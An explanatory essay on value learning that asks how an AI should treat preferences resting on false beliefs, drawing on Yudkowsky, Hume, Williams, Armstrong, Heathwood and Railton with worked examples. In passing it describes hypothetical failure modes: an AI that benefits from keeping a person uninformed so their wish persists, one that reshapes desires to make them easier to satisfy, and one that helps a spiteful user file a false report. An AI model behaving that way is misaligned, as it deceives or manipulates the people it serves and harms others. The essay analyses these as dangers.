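# Separating a person's false beliefs from their preferences when deciding what an AI should optimise for

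## What does it mean for a preference to rest on a false belief?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they want, and the obvious evidence is what they ask for and what they choose. Researchers call the attempt to build this account value learning. One difficulty is that people's requests depend partly on their beliefs, and some of those beliefs are false. Granting a request based on a false belief can leave the person without what they hoped to get from it.

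*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives the simplest case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the person he is asking knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do exactly what he said, but it plainly wouldn't help him.

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. All four reasons apply to Fred, but in other cases only some of them may apply. Somebody who gets the wrong thing may adapt and end up content, so they never regret the choice even though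 they didn't get what they wanted. Somebody who makes a sensible bet and loses is disappointed without having made a mistake.

Suppose a person, H, wants to date someone because H expects the relationship to bring happiness and respect, but H is wrong about both. An AI might trace the wish back to happiness and respect and pursue those, or it might work out what H would want if H knew the facts. Both approaches require identifying what is wrong with the wish, which we need a few definitions to do.

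A belief is what a person takes to be true, with a degree of confidence that can be written as a probability. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. A preference is underlying if the person wants something for its own sake, and derived if they want it because they believe it leads to something else they want. (The choice theorists Dietrich and List credit a similar distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic preference, to Georg Henrik von Wright's 1963 work on the logic of preference.) H's wish to be happy is presumably underlying. H's wish for the relationship is at least partly derived, and a false belief about the effects of relationships can damage only the derived part.

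Beliefs come in degrees, so the amount by which a false belief distorts a preference does too, and expected value is the usual way to measure it. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, calculates expected value by multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. For example, a one-in-four chance of something worth 10 has an expected value of 2.5.

### Hume's fruit and Williams's petrol

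In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that a passion, a word he used for desires as well as emotions, can count as unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief that something exists, or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end. Hume wrote that he might want a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Similarly, when he wills an action as a means to something else, his willing is only "secondary", and he becomes indifferent to the action once he learns that it won't have the effect.

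Strictly, Hume thought that even in these cases the judgement is at fault, not the passion. If he is right, no fact can show an underlying preference to be mistaken. He accepted this even for a man who preferred the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. So an AI that corrects H's false beliefs leaves H's underlying preferences as they were, however odd or unpleasant.

His claim that passions yield to the truth at once and without opposition is more doubtful, because people sometimes go on pining for someone after learning that what they believed about that person was false. Longing that outlasts the belief may mean that part of the wish never depended on the belief, or it may be habit.

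Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, gave the standard modern example. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. Yet the man acts rationally relative to his false belief, and his desire and belief together explain why he drinks. Derek Parfit (2001) stated the general principle that facts give us reasons, while whether our desires are rational depends on our beliefs. An AI therefore can't find mistaken preferences by looking for people who reason badly, because people like the man in Williams's example reason well from false beliefs.

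Williams also noticed that the man's desire can be described in two ways. It could be a desire to drink what is in this bottle, which he has only because of his false belief. It could also be a desire for gin, in which case nothing is wrong with the desire and his only mistake is thinking that this bottle will satisfy it. If he says "pass me that bottle", his words fit the first description, but a friend who knows the bottle contains petrol will act on the second.

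### How much of the wish depends on the belief

Means and ends of this kind have a formula, which de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposed as a basis for AI systems that infer what people value. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She doesn't care about being vaccinated as such. She wants not to have flu, she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk, and she values the vaccination by the difference she expects it to make. In general:

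V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, r(o) is its intrinsic value (what it is worth for its own sake), and the x's are the other outcomes that the person thinks o affects. Impact is a difference between two expected values, one for the case where o happens and one for the case where it doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

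P stands for the person's own probabilities, P(x|o) for the probability of x given o, and ¬x for x not happening. Because the probabilities of x and ¬x add up to one, a line of algebra reduces this to a product:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|¬o)]

The first bracket represents how much better the person thinks things are with x than without it, which is what they want. The second represents their belief about how much more likely o makes x. An error about what o does affects the second bracket but not the first. This is the whole basis for hoping that an AI could correct the person's belief without changing what they want.

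The subtraction in the second bracket matters. As de Font-Reaulx points out, a vaccine is worth nothing to someone who is already immune, however much they dread flu, because it doesn't change their chances of catching it. He adds that the probabilities should describe what would follow if someone brought o about, leaving aside anything that o is merely a sign of. Suppose H believes that cheerful people find partners more easily. News that H had found a partner would then be evidence that H was already cheerful, but that cheerfulness should not count towards the value of the relationship.

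In H's case, using invented numbers, the relationship has an intrinsic value of 1. Happiness is worth 10, respect is worth 4, and lacking either is worth 0. H puts the chance of being happy at 0.8 with the relationship and 0.3 without it, and the chance of being respected at 0.7 with it and 0.4 without it. The true chance of happiness is 0.25 with the relationship and 0.3 without it, and the relationship has no effect on respect.

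| Part of the value | On H's beliefs | On the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship for its own sake | 1 | 1 |
| Happiness | 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 | 10 × (0.25 − 0.3) = −0.5 |
| Respect | 4 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 1.2 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 7.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose that H could do something else instead, which is worth 2, and that H judges its value correctly. The relationship has a much higher expected value than this alternative on H's beliefs, but a lower one on the true probabilities. H's preference for the relationship then rests on a false belief in the full sense, because correcting the error would reverse the ranking.

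But if H valued the relationship for its own sake at 4 instead of 1, the true total would be 3.5. H would still be wrong about happiness and respect, but right to prefer the relationship to the alternative. This holds for any intrinsic value above 2.5. If the intrinsic value stayed at 1 and H were wrong only about respect, the total would fall from 7.2 to 6 and the ranking wouldn't change. So finding an error isn't enough. The AI also has to know how much of the preference depends on it, and it can't learn that from expertise on relationships because it is a fact about H's mind.

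By the same arithmetic, with the intrinsic value at 1 and no effect on respect, the relationship is better than the alternative only if H's real chance of happiness with it is above 0.4. An AI that could establish that the chance was well below 0.4 wouldn't need the exact figure.

The sum is valid only if H wants happiness and respect separately. If H wanted respect partly because respect would make H happy, adding the two lines would count some of the happiness twice.

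### Where the error can lie

Fred and the gin drinker are wrong about which option is which. So is Ben, a shopper in de Font-Reaulx's paper who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf believing that it contains tuna. These are the easiest cases because what the person wants is clear, and checking the label or looking inside the box shows which option is which.

People can also be wrong about what an option causes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a smoker who falsely believes that smoking has negligible effects on health and would otherwise not smoke. H's belief about respect is this kind of error. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect people's preferences, cites earlier work by the same authors, which found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education and that correcting the theories changed those preferences. This is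 some evidence that Hume's pattern holds, at least in part, outside philosophers' examples.

AI assistants also encounter errors about causes in their daily work. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether AI models can work out a user's hidden misconception. Each scenario contains something the user observes, the true state of affairs, the user's firm but incorrect theory, and a request that follows from the theory. The observation has to be compatible with both the truth and the misconception, and the request must not reveal the misconception. A scenario with this structure might involve a user who sees a slow website, is certain that the database is to blame, and asks for help rewriting the queries when the cause is an oversized image. This resembles Fred's case, except that the assistant has to infer the mistaken belief, whereas Fred's helper knew about his guess.

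H's error about happiness is trickier because it concerns how one will feel. Hume described this kind of error in another section of the *Treatise*, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, using the example of a fruit that looks delicious from a distance but is really disagreeable. He distinguished this from the error of choosing the wrong way to reach the fruit, and he thought both were innocent mistakes of fact. Williams described a subtler version, in which someone wants a change because they haven't sufficiently imagined what it would be like, and loses the desire once they have a more concrete sense of it.

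It isn't obvious where such an error belongs in the formula. The table treats happiness as a separate outcome with its own probability, so the mistake counts as a false belief. But if H is wrong about how good it would be simply to be with this person, the mistake is in r(o), the term that was supposed to hold only wants. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, and by that definition the man who longs for the fruit never valued eating it. One can define valuation this way, but then a person's own report of an underlying preference can be wrong, and the division between the two brackets becomes unclear for the most interesting human wishes.

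Lastly, the thing a person wants may not exist. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate, so wants to drive to the supermarket, so wants to get into the car, so pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop. There is no longer a reason to take any of these steps, but a person who missed the broadcast would still want the keys because they believe the shop has chocolate.

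### Lost bets and weakness of will

If H's chance of happiness really were 0.8, one in five people in H's position would still end up unhappy, even though their choice was reasonable and rested on no false belief. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes reducible uncertainty, which better information could remove, from irreducible randomness, which it couldn't. Only reducible uncertainty matters for judging whether someone's beliefs are mistaken.

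For forecasts, the paper recommends measures such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). If many people in H's position say 0.8 when the true chance is 0.25, they will average a score of 0.49, where lower is better. Had they said 0.25, they would have averaged about 0.19, and no forecast could lower that score without new information about the individual cases. The remaining 0.30 comes from the error in their forecasts. A single unhappy relationship is almost no evidence of whether a forecasting error or chance was responsible, so an AI can't infer a false belief from a bad result.

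The boundary also depends on what anyone is in a position to know. If Fred thought the odds were even and picked box A on a whim, he believed nothing false and was only ignorant. But the diamond was already in box B, and the person he asked knew it, so that person could have reduced Fred's uncertainty.

Weakness of will is different from false belief. Hume observed that people often knowingly act against their own interest when a violent passion overcomes a calm one. A smoker who knows the risks and wants to stop, but lights up anyway, has no false belief to correct. Neither does a smoker who knows the risks and thinks the pleasure is worth them. All of them buy the same cigarettes as the smoker in de Font-Reaulx's example, but only that smoker would change course on hearing the medical facts. Williams held that a person can also lack any interest in getting what they need, even after careful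 reflection, without being wrong about anything.

### When an AI optimises the stated wish

A person who wants the car keys because they want chocolate from the supermarket can put the keys down when they hear about the earthquake. An AI given only the goal "get this person to the supermarket" will still drive there, even if it knows more about the earthquake than the person heard on the radio, because its goal doesn't include the reason for the trip.

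Something similar can happen when the AI learns the goal by watching. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and works out a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain it. De Font-Reaulx argues that a program that observed Miriam at the clinic might well conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary utility function, which records only how a person ranks outcomes, has the same limitation. It can represent that Miriam values both vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because she wants to avoid flu.

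In H's case, an AI that has stored the relationship's value as 7.2 will work to bring the relationship about. If it later learns that the true probabilities make the relationship worth 0.5, its goal won't change, because the stored 7.2 no longer depends on any probability. It also won't look for a better route to happiness and respect, because neither appears in its goal. A more capable AI makes this worse because it gets H into the relationship faster and over more obstacles. Yudkowsky advised anyone who finds a genie in a bottle to lock it in a safe unless it attends to what they want as well as to what they decide.

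A further hazard arises if the AI's success depends on granting the wish as stated. H might drop the wish on learning the truth, leaving the AI nothing to grant, so the AI does better by its own measure if H never finds out. To guard against this, *Constructive Alignment* proposes a minimum rule that a system should not, on average, increase the errors in the beliefs from which people form their preferences. A system could follow that rule and still give Fred box A every time he asked, because the rule doesn't require it to correct errors he already has.

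## Can an AI trace a mistaken wish back to what the person wanted from it?

One proposal is that the AI should drop the derived preference and pursue the underlying ones. In H's case, it would work towards happiness and respect, and help with the relationship only if that would serve these goals.

The dating case comes from Stuart Armstrong, who published a research agenda on learning human preferences in 2019 while he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He set out a procedure for combining everything one person wants at roughly one moment into a single utility function. An AI with that function as its goal would keep "being happy" and "being respected" as H's preferences, and would push H away from the relationship if H was deluded about what it would accomplish. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility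 function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he called the agenda a prerelease version. He gave it about a 10% chance of working as a route to safe AI, and a 95% chance of containing ideas that would help other approaches.

### How the procedure works

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Mindermann and Armstrong, argues that people's behaviour can't reveal what they want unless we know how rational they are. Armstrong therefore looks in people's mental models for partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect. For example, someone might prefer going to the cinema with a friend to going alone. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and leaves out almost everything else. Armstrong admits that treating these comparisons as the person's real preferences is a normative assumption, one that observed behaviour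 can't supply.

His examples of partial preferences include "I wish I was rich" and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging. The wish to avoid the alley clearly derives from the wish not to be mugged. So the inputs include means as well as ends, and H's wish to date this person is an input alongside H's wish to be happy.

The AI also has to work out what the parts of the mental model refer to. Armstrong proposes testing what each part predicts about the world. If a pattern of brain activity supposedly stands for hunger, it should predict that the person will eat, and if it predicts sex instead, the label is wrong. If the pattern labelled "respect" in H's brain only ever predicted party invitations, then H would want popularity, and an AI that set out to get H respect would be pursuing the wrong thing.

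*One-step hypothetical preferences* points out that people have few of their preferences in mind at any given moment. The AI therefore needs a way to bring out the others. Armstrong's method is the one-step hypothetical, a brief description of a situation that makes the person imagine it and reach a preference. He wants answers that come from a single comparison. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life. The question "Would you rather your friends looked up to you or ignored you?" should also get this kind of answer, but "Should you date this person?" will probably set off a long chain of reasoning that mixes several preferences.

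Asking a person questions can also change their answers. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, thought an AI could ask someone one or two questions about a violin before their attitude to it shifted and distorted their later answers. A reader wondered whether the earlier answers might be the distorted ones. Another reader, commenting on *One step hypotheticals*, suggested that a person might answer at random and then invent reasons to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that this matters little because nobody would actually ask all the questions. The person's preferences are whatever they would answer, and the AI has to predict most of those answers. The method therefore relies heavily on the AI's model of the person. This is awkward in H's case, because the most revealing question is whether H would still want the relationship if it made H no happier, and just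 asking it could change H's mind.

Each partial preference then gets a weight for how strongly the person feels it. Armstrong would lower the weights of preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations. He also says that some preferences are factually wrong, including those in which people imagine a lasting satisfaction that they wouldn't feel. H's belief about happiness may well be an example of this mistake.

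Next, the AI groups similar preferences and generalises them. A fear of being mugged in one alley might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. "I hated it when they laughed at me" and "I'd like my sister to take me seriously" might both be grouped as preferences about respect. Armstrong thought standard machine learning could do this. One reader objected that no standard technique could generalise a preference for happy conscious experiences to every physical system, since nobody knows how to tell which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed, but saw this as a problem about what the concepts refer to.

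The AI needs the preferences on a common scale before it can add them up. The method Armstrong was using in 2019 gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. Suppose three possible outcomes rate 0, 2 and 10 for respect. The average is 4, so the AI subtracts 4 from each and divides by 6, which gives about −0.67, −0.33 and 1. It then multiplies each score by the preference's weight and adds the result to the scores for H's other preferences. Armstrong thinks preferences about one's own identity are more fragile, so he combines them with something close to taking the minimum. That way, a large gain on one can't easily make up for losing another.

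People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, and these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. His *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that only preferences about the bins should matter. Two of its other preferences, with weights of 2 and 1, don't involve the bins, so both weights fall to zero. Similarly, if H wanted respect with a weight of 4 but wished equally strongly not to care what others think, the weight on respect would fall to zero and the AI would be left with happiness to optimise for.

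The result is a utility function covering both the world and the person. Armstrong wants one because he thinks other kinds of goal are less stable and tend to drift, sometimes depending only on the order in which choices come up. For H, the function would include happiness, respect and however much H values the relationship for its own sake. The AI would then use its own knowledge to work out how to bring these about.

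### Mistakes go, malice stays

Under Armstrong's rule, the procedure either removes a preference that rests on a factual error or makes it conditional. For example, "trees can think, so..." becomes "if trees could think, then...". H's conditional preference would be "if this relationship would make me happy and respected, I want it".

In H's case it hardly matters whether the AI deletes the wish or makes it conditional, because an AI that still valued H's happiness would favour the relationship again if it learned that the relationship would make H happy after all. Making the wish conditional is safer when the AI hasn't worked out what lies behind it, because deleting it would remove the only trace of what the person cared about.

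The rule applies only to errors of fact. Armstrong accepts that if a person is bigoted or selfish, their utility function will be too. Consider a man who wants his neighbour's shop to fail because he wrongly believes the neighbour cheated him. The procedure drops this wish or makes it conditional on the neighbour having cheated him. But if he just enjoys seeing the neighbour ruined, the wish stays, and correcting his other beliefs makes things worse for the neighbour. Suppose he thinks a bad review would close the shop, when only a false report to the tax office would. An AI that kept his goal but corrected his method would file the report.

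Armstrong would remove preferences for harming others at a later stage, when someone combines the utility functions of many people. He left that stage out of the agenda. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said the boundary between preferences to keep and preferences to remove was unclear, since enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess seems fine and wanting someone lowered into boiling acid does not. An AI that served only one person would never combine utility functions, so it would need some other restriction.

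To explain why he wouldn't improve people further, Armstrong imagined a version of himself who wanted to be more compassionate. Once improved, that version wanted to be more compassionate still, and this continued until he valued rocks as much as humans and got rid of the humans to protect the mountains. Each step looked like an improvement to him when he took it. Armstrong would rather keep the result close to the preferences he started with.

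Even so, the person has no veto. Armstrong says that some preferences will inevitably be lost because they rest on false beliefs, whatever the person thinks of the result. He also expects most people to reject any account a computer gives of their preferences, and says he has no way to capture that reaction within the system. This is a serious gap for H. If the AI tells H that H really wants happiness and respect, and H answers "no, I want this person", H may resent being told but may also be right.

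The toy model includes one corrected error, but it differs from H's. A second robot joins the first, and before work starts the first robot says it doesn't care which of them puts the objects in the bins. Halfway through, it cares a good deal, and puts its own score first until it catches up with the other robot. Suppose the first robot has a strong meta-preference for following the preferences it expects to have later, and wrongly expects those to match its present ones. The procedure uses the preferences it will actually have. This is a mistake about oneself, as H's mistake about happiness partly is. But the correction depends on the robot wanting its future preferences to count. Without that meta-preference, the procedure uses a default set by the designer. The toy model has no robot that wants something only because it is wrong about what the thing causes.

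### Does anyone need to correct the desire at all?

The philosopher Chris Heathwood also relied on the difference between means and ends, but he reached a different conclusion about correction. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) argues that a theory of welfare can count people's actual desires, including mistaken ones, and still explain why getting what you want is sometimes bad for you. Rival theories use idealisation, which replaces actual desires with the ones the person would have if they were informed and thinking clearly.

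His theory counts only basic desires, which we have been calling underlying preferences. Satisfying one is good for the person and frustrating one is bad, in proportion to the desire's intensity, and the welfare in a life is the sum of these goods and bads. The person must also still want the thing when they get it.

He answers the objection that the theory is false because some desires are defective and the theory implies that none are. A desire is defective if satisfying it doesn't make the person better off.

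Heathwood replies that "defective" can mean two things, and that one premise fails on each meaning. It can mean that satisfying the desire would make the person's whole life go worse. Such desires certainly exist, but the theory allows for them, so the second premise is false. Or it can mean that satisfying the desire is bad in itself, apart from its consequences. He argues that no desire is defective in that sense, so the first premise is false.

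His example is a thirsty man beside a polluted river. Suppose the man's desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 5, and drinking would make him ill and frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 20 (the numbers are invented).

| | Thirst | Illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life, doesn't drink | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Whole life, drinks from the river | +5 | −20 | −15 |
| First few minutes only, doesn't drink | −5 | 0 | −5 |
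| First few minutes only, drinks | +5 | 0 | +5 |

Everyone agrees that drinking makes his life worse overall. But if we count only the time before he falls ill, he is better off for having drunk, so there was nothing wrong with quenching his thirst in itself. The theory implies both results without relying on what he would have wanted if he had known about the pollution.

The example involves two desires, though. The man's desire to drink from this river depends on a mistake, but Heathwood's sums count his desire to quench his thirst, which doesn't. A 2010 post on the blog Atheist Ethicist proposes a test to separate the two. Suppose a restaurant next to the river offers the man a free glass of cold water. If he takes it without regret, he never wanted to drink from the river for its own sake. The post concludes that ill-informed desires for ends don't exist, and that the whole problem disappears.

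That conclusion is too strong. Suppose H wants to be with someone for their own sake, but only because H thinks they are kind. They are not, and H never finds out. If H's basic desire is to be with this person, H gets it, nothing later goes wrong, and on Heathwood's theory H's life has no defect. If the desire is to be with someone kind, it is frustrated every day without H noticing. How well off H is therefore depends on how we describe the desire. Williams found the same ambiguity in the case of the man who wants the bottle of petrol. Heathwood might accept that H is well off on the first description, since he says the same of someone who buys a gadget because of an infomercial and remains pleased with it.

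So the argument works when the mistake is about means and does damage later, but adopting it wouldn't save an AI any work. Although Heathwood's theory doesn't need an informed version of the man, whoever adds up the two lives has to know that the river is polluted. An AI advising H would still have to forecast both of H's possible lives and know which of H's desires were basic.

Armstrong's utility function also fixes H's preferences at the start, which avoids the risk that an AI will change what H wants to make it easier to satisfy. Heathwood compares lives by the desires that people have while living them, and he allows that someone who will never be able to afford fancy dinners may do better to keep a taste for mashed potatoes. That is reasonable advice for a person, but an AI that tried to maximise total desire satisfaction could raise it by giving H easier desires. If H stopped caring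 about respect, for example, the lack of it would stop counting.

Heathwood himself thought the simple theory was probably false, because it also counts desires about things remote from the person's own life. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) later distinguished two senses of wanting something, being disposed to try to get it and being genuinely attracted to it. This matters for an AI that learns by watching people, since H could pursue a relationship energetically out of habit or duty rather than attraction.

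### When people can't tell their means from their ends

Armstrong and Heathwood both need to know which wishes are underlying. In a passage that de Font-Reaulx quotes, Hume describes how the search for them should go. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, so the chain ends there.

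Armstrong concedes that people don't keep means and ends apart this well. He gives the example of someone who would want to be an anarchist if, and only if, anarchism turned out to make humanity flourish most. Learning the truth about anarchism would feel to that person like a change in their values, although only their beliefs would change. Armstrong sees an advantage in this, because an AI could allow much of what people think of as moral growth just by letting them learn facts.

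Tracing a wish back to what the person wanted from it is less helpful when people misreport their reasons. Armstrong also observes that people often make up a justification for what they wanted to do anyway, and that some of them cling to it. H may have fallen for someone first and said afterwards that the relationship would bring happiness. In that case, refuting the claim about happiness would not change the wish. An AI that took H's explanation at face value and steered H away from the relationship would mistake an underlying preference for a derived one and frustrate it.

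As the glass of water example suggests, the AI could check by asking H to choose between the relationship and the same amount of happiness and respect from some other source. If H would take the substitute without regret, the relationship was a means to those things. If H hesitates, some of the wish is probably for the relationship itself. This test seems better than asking H for reasons, but it requires H to imagine both options accurately, and H may have formed the mistaken wish by imagining things wrongly.

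Some wishes also have no substitute. Armstrong uses the term "gratifications" for preferences about how one achieves something, such as winning a game by a brilliant strategy instead of merely winning it. If H wants to be happy with this person, an AI that shortened the wish to "being happy" would leave out part of it.

People can also come to value a means for its own sake. Someone takes up running to lose weight, comes to love it, and then learns that it did almost nothing for their weight. They will probably keep running, because their preference began with a false belief but no longer depends on it. Armstrong's procedure can handle this because it records what the person wants now. Running would appear in the runner's mental models as good in itself, with its own weighting, so the preference would survive the correction. De Font-Reaulx's formula handles it too, because the runner's new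 love of running raises the intrinsic value of running.

Timing is a harder problem. If the AI examines H's preferences in the first week, it finds a mistake about happiness and steers H away from the relationship. If it waits a year, H may have become so attached that the relationship is now the right choice, even though the attachment exists only because nobody corrected the mistake. Armstrong considers averaging a person's preferences over a period, but says a short period gives too much influence to passing urges and a long one leaves more room for manipulation and drift. Whatever the period, averaging doesn't settle whether an attachment that grew out of a false belief should count for less than any other.

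### What a record of reasons adds

De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI should store the connections between the things a person values and use them to infer one value from another, because a utility function alone leaves out people's reasons. If the AI knows that Miriam wants to avoid flu and trusts the vaccine, it can predict that she will probably get the injection. It can also reason backwards from seeing her at the clinic to her wish to avoid flu.

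Inferring the underlying preference from a mistaken wish is less secure. Miriam might be at the clinic because her employer insists on it, and an AI that misunderstood her beliefs would also misidentify her underlying preference. With H, the AI could infer a wish for happiness, respect, money or company from the same courtship. The accuracy of the record depends on whether the AI has attributed the right beliefs to the person.

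When the AI has those beliefs right, it can correct the wishes it has seen and also predict ones it hasn't. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. Similarly, an AI that knew H wanted respect could predict that H would hate being mocked by a partner, even if that had never happened.

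I think this is compatible with Armstrong's argument that a utility function can capture almost any pattern of preferences, because the two describe different stages of the work. Once the AI knows that H values happiness and respect, it can act on a utility function over those two things, using its own knowledge of relationships to find the means. But to learn which things belong in the function, it needs to know what H believes and what H wants from the relationship. If it learns only H's preference ranking, it will include the relationship as an end. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a broader case against treating preferences as basic, both in describing people and in deciding what an AI ought to do.

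Armstrong's later work moved in a similar direction. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, covers what happens when an AI's understanding of the world improves but its goals keep their original definitions. The outcome is likely to be very bad, and part of the remedy is to update the goals as the understanding improves. An AI that knew why H wanted the relationship could update its goal as it learned more about relationships.

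De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the AI should help his misinformed smoker to smoke. Armstrong's rule would remove the preference for smoking. An AI with a good record of the smoker's reasons could predict that they would quit if they learned the facts, but it would still need a rule about whether to buy the cigarettes.

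## Can an AI ask what the person would want if they knew the facts?

An AI could ask whether H would still want the relationship after learning the truth about it, rather than what H hoped to get from it. The answer is H's informed preference, which is what H would prefer if they knew the relevant facts.

People often work out what someone else would want if they knew the facts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page on AI alignment, gives the example of someone who asks a friend to bring them orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade, imagines what the person would ask for if they could see the shelf, and brings the lemonade. The friend needs an idea of how the person chooses, a fact the person doesn't know, and a guess at what they would choose if they knew it. An AI would need all three and could get any of them wrong.

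*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. An AI that imagined her knowing this would predict that she'd drop the wish, which is the result we want for H. Sobel also considers someone who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste. This person has no wish that the AI could trace back to its reasons, but the AI can still ask what they would want if they knew how pineapple tasted.

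### How much does the informed person know?

Versions of the test differ in how much they require of the person. In John Stuart Mill's version, as Sobel describes it, someone fully acquainted with both options judges which one they prefer for its own sake, leaving morality aside. Henry Sidgwick gave the person a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what they want. Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and the philosopher David Lewis only that they could imagine the options accurately. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Richard Brandt also supported theories of this kind.

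Removing a person's false beliefs can lead to different preferences than giving them accurate ones. Someone who has never thought about pineapple may have no false beliefs about it, so removing false beliefs wouldn't make them want any, but giving them an accurate idea of the taste would.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, noticed that what a person would want for themselves if they were fully informed can be a poor guide to what is good for them as they are. Suppose H becomes H-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of H's mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in choosing how to achieve a goal. H-Plus doesn't want more information, because H-Plus already has it all, but more information might still do H a lot of good. Railton therefore asks what H-Plus would want H to want if H-Plus were about to be in H's position.

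His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows the facts, knows this and that clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness. He takes into account how unpleasant Lonnie would find them, and still wants Lonnie to drink them.

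According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, recommends them because of those facts, but his recommendation doesn't make them good. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist might give a radioactive decay a probability of one fifth, but only because the laws of physics already make that its probability.

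This is convenient for an AI, because evidence about dehydration and Lonnie's stomach would be enough. The AI doesn't have to build a convincing Lonnie-Plus and question him. H's case is harder because the relevant facts include how H would feel about living with a particular person.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what an improved Fred would choose. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI acting for all of humanity should look for what people would wish if they "knew more", thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

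In the diamond case, "knew more" is enough. The AI adds the fact that the diamond is in box B and leaves Fred otherwise unchanged. The other improvements can change how Fred reasons and what he cares about. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to grow out of hating anyone. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred with less hatred, who would be horrified by the plan, and concludes that the killing isn't part of Fred's volition. To reach that conclusion, the AI has to decide which of Fred's feelings to reduce, which goes beyond correcting a false belief about the world.

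One of the three measures he suggested for how far to trust an extrapolation is distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. If someone showed Fred that the diamond is in box B, he would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. His change of heart about Steve is at medium distance, because it would take a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious to him. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, he would need years of study to say what he would want an AI's code to look like. The distance is long if Fred as he is now would find the answer incomprehensible, not merely annoying.

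Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would choose box B every time, so there is no spread. But if he studied AI for years, he could write very different programs depending on how those years went.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet still be indignant when he finds box A empty. Giving him box A would then make him complain, and giving him box B would go against an instruction he won't reconsider.

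Distance, spread and muddle could all come up in H's case. The distance is short if H would give up the relationship after seeing a few figures. There is spread if H's answer would depend on H's mood that day, and muddle if H would resent a warning and also resent not getting one.

Yudkowsky thought that distance and spread should weaken the case for "do this" much faster than the case for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to make everyone fill their lives with them. Similarly, a prediction that a much wiser H would regret the relationship could be a reason for the AI to hesitate, but the AI shouldn't enrol H in a monastery because it predicts that a much wiser H would join one. When there is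 too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open and ask a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

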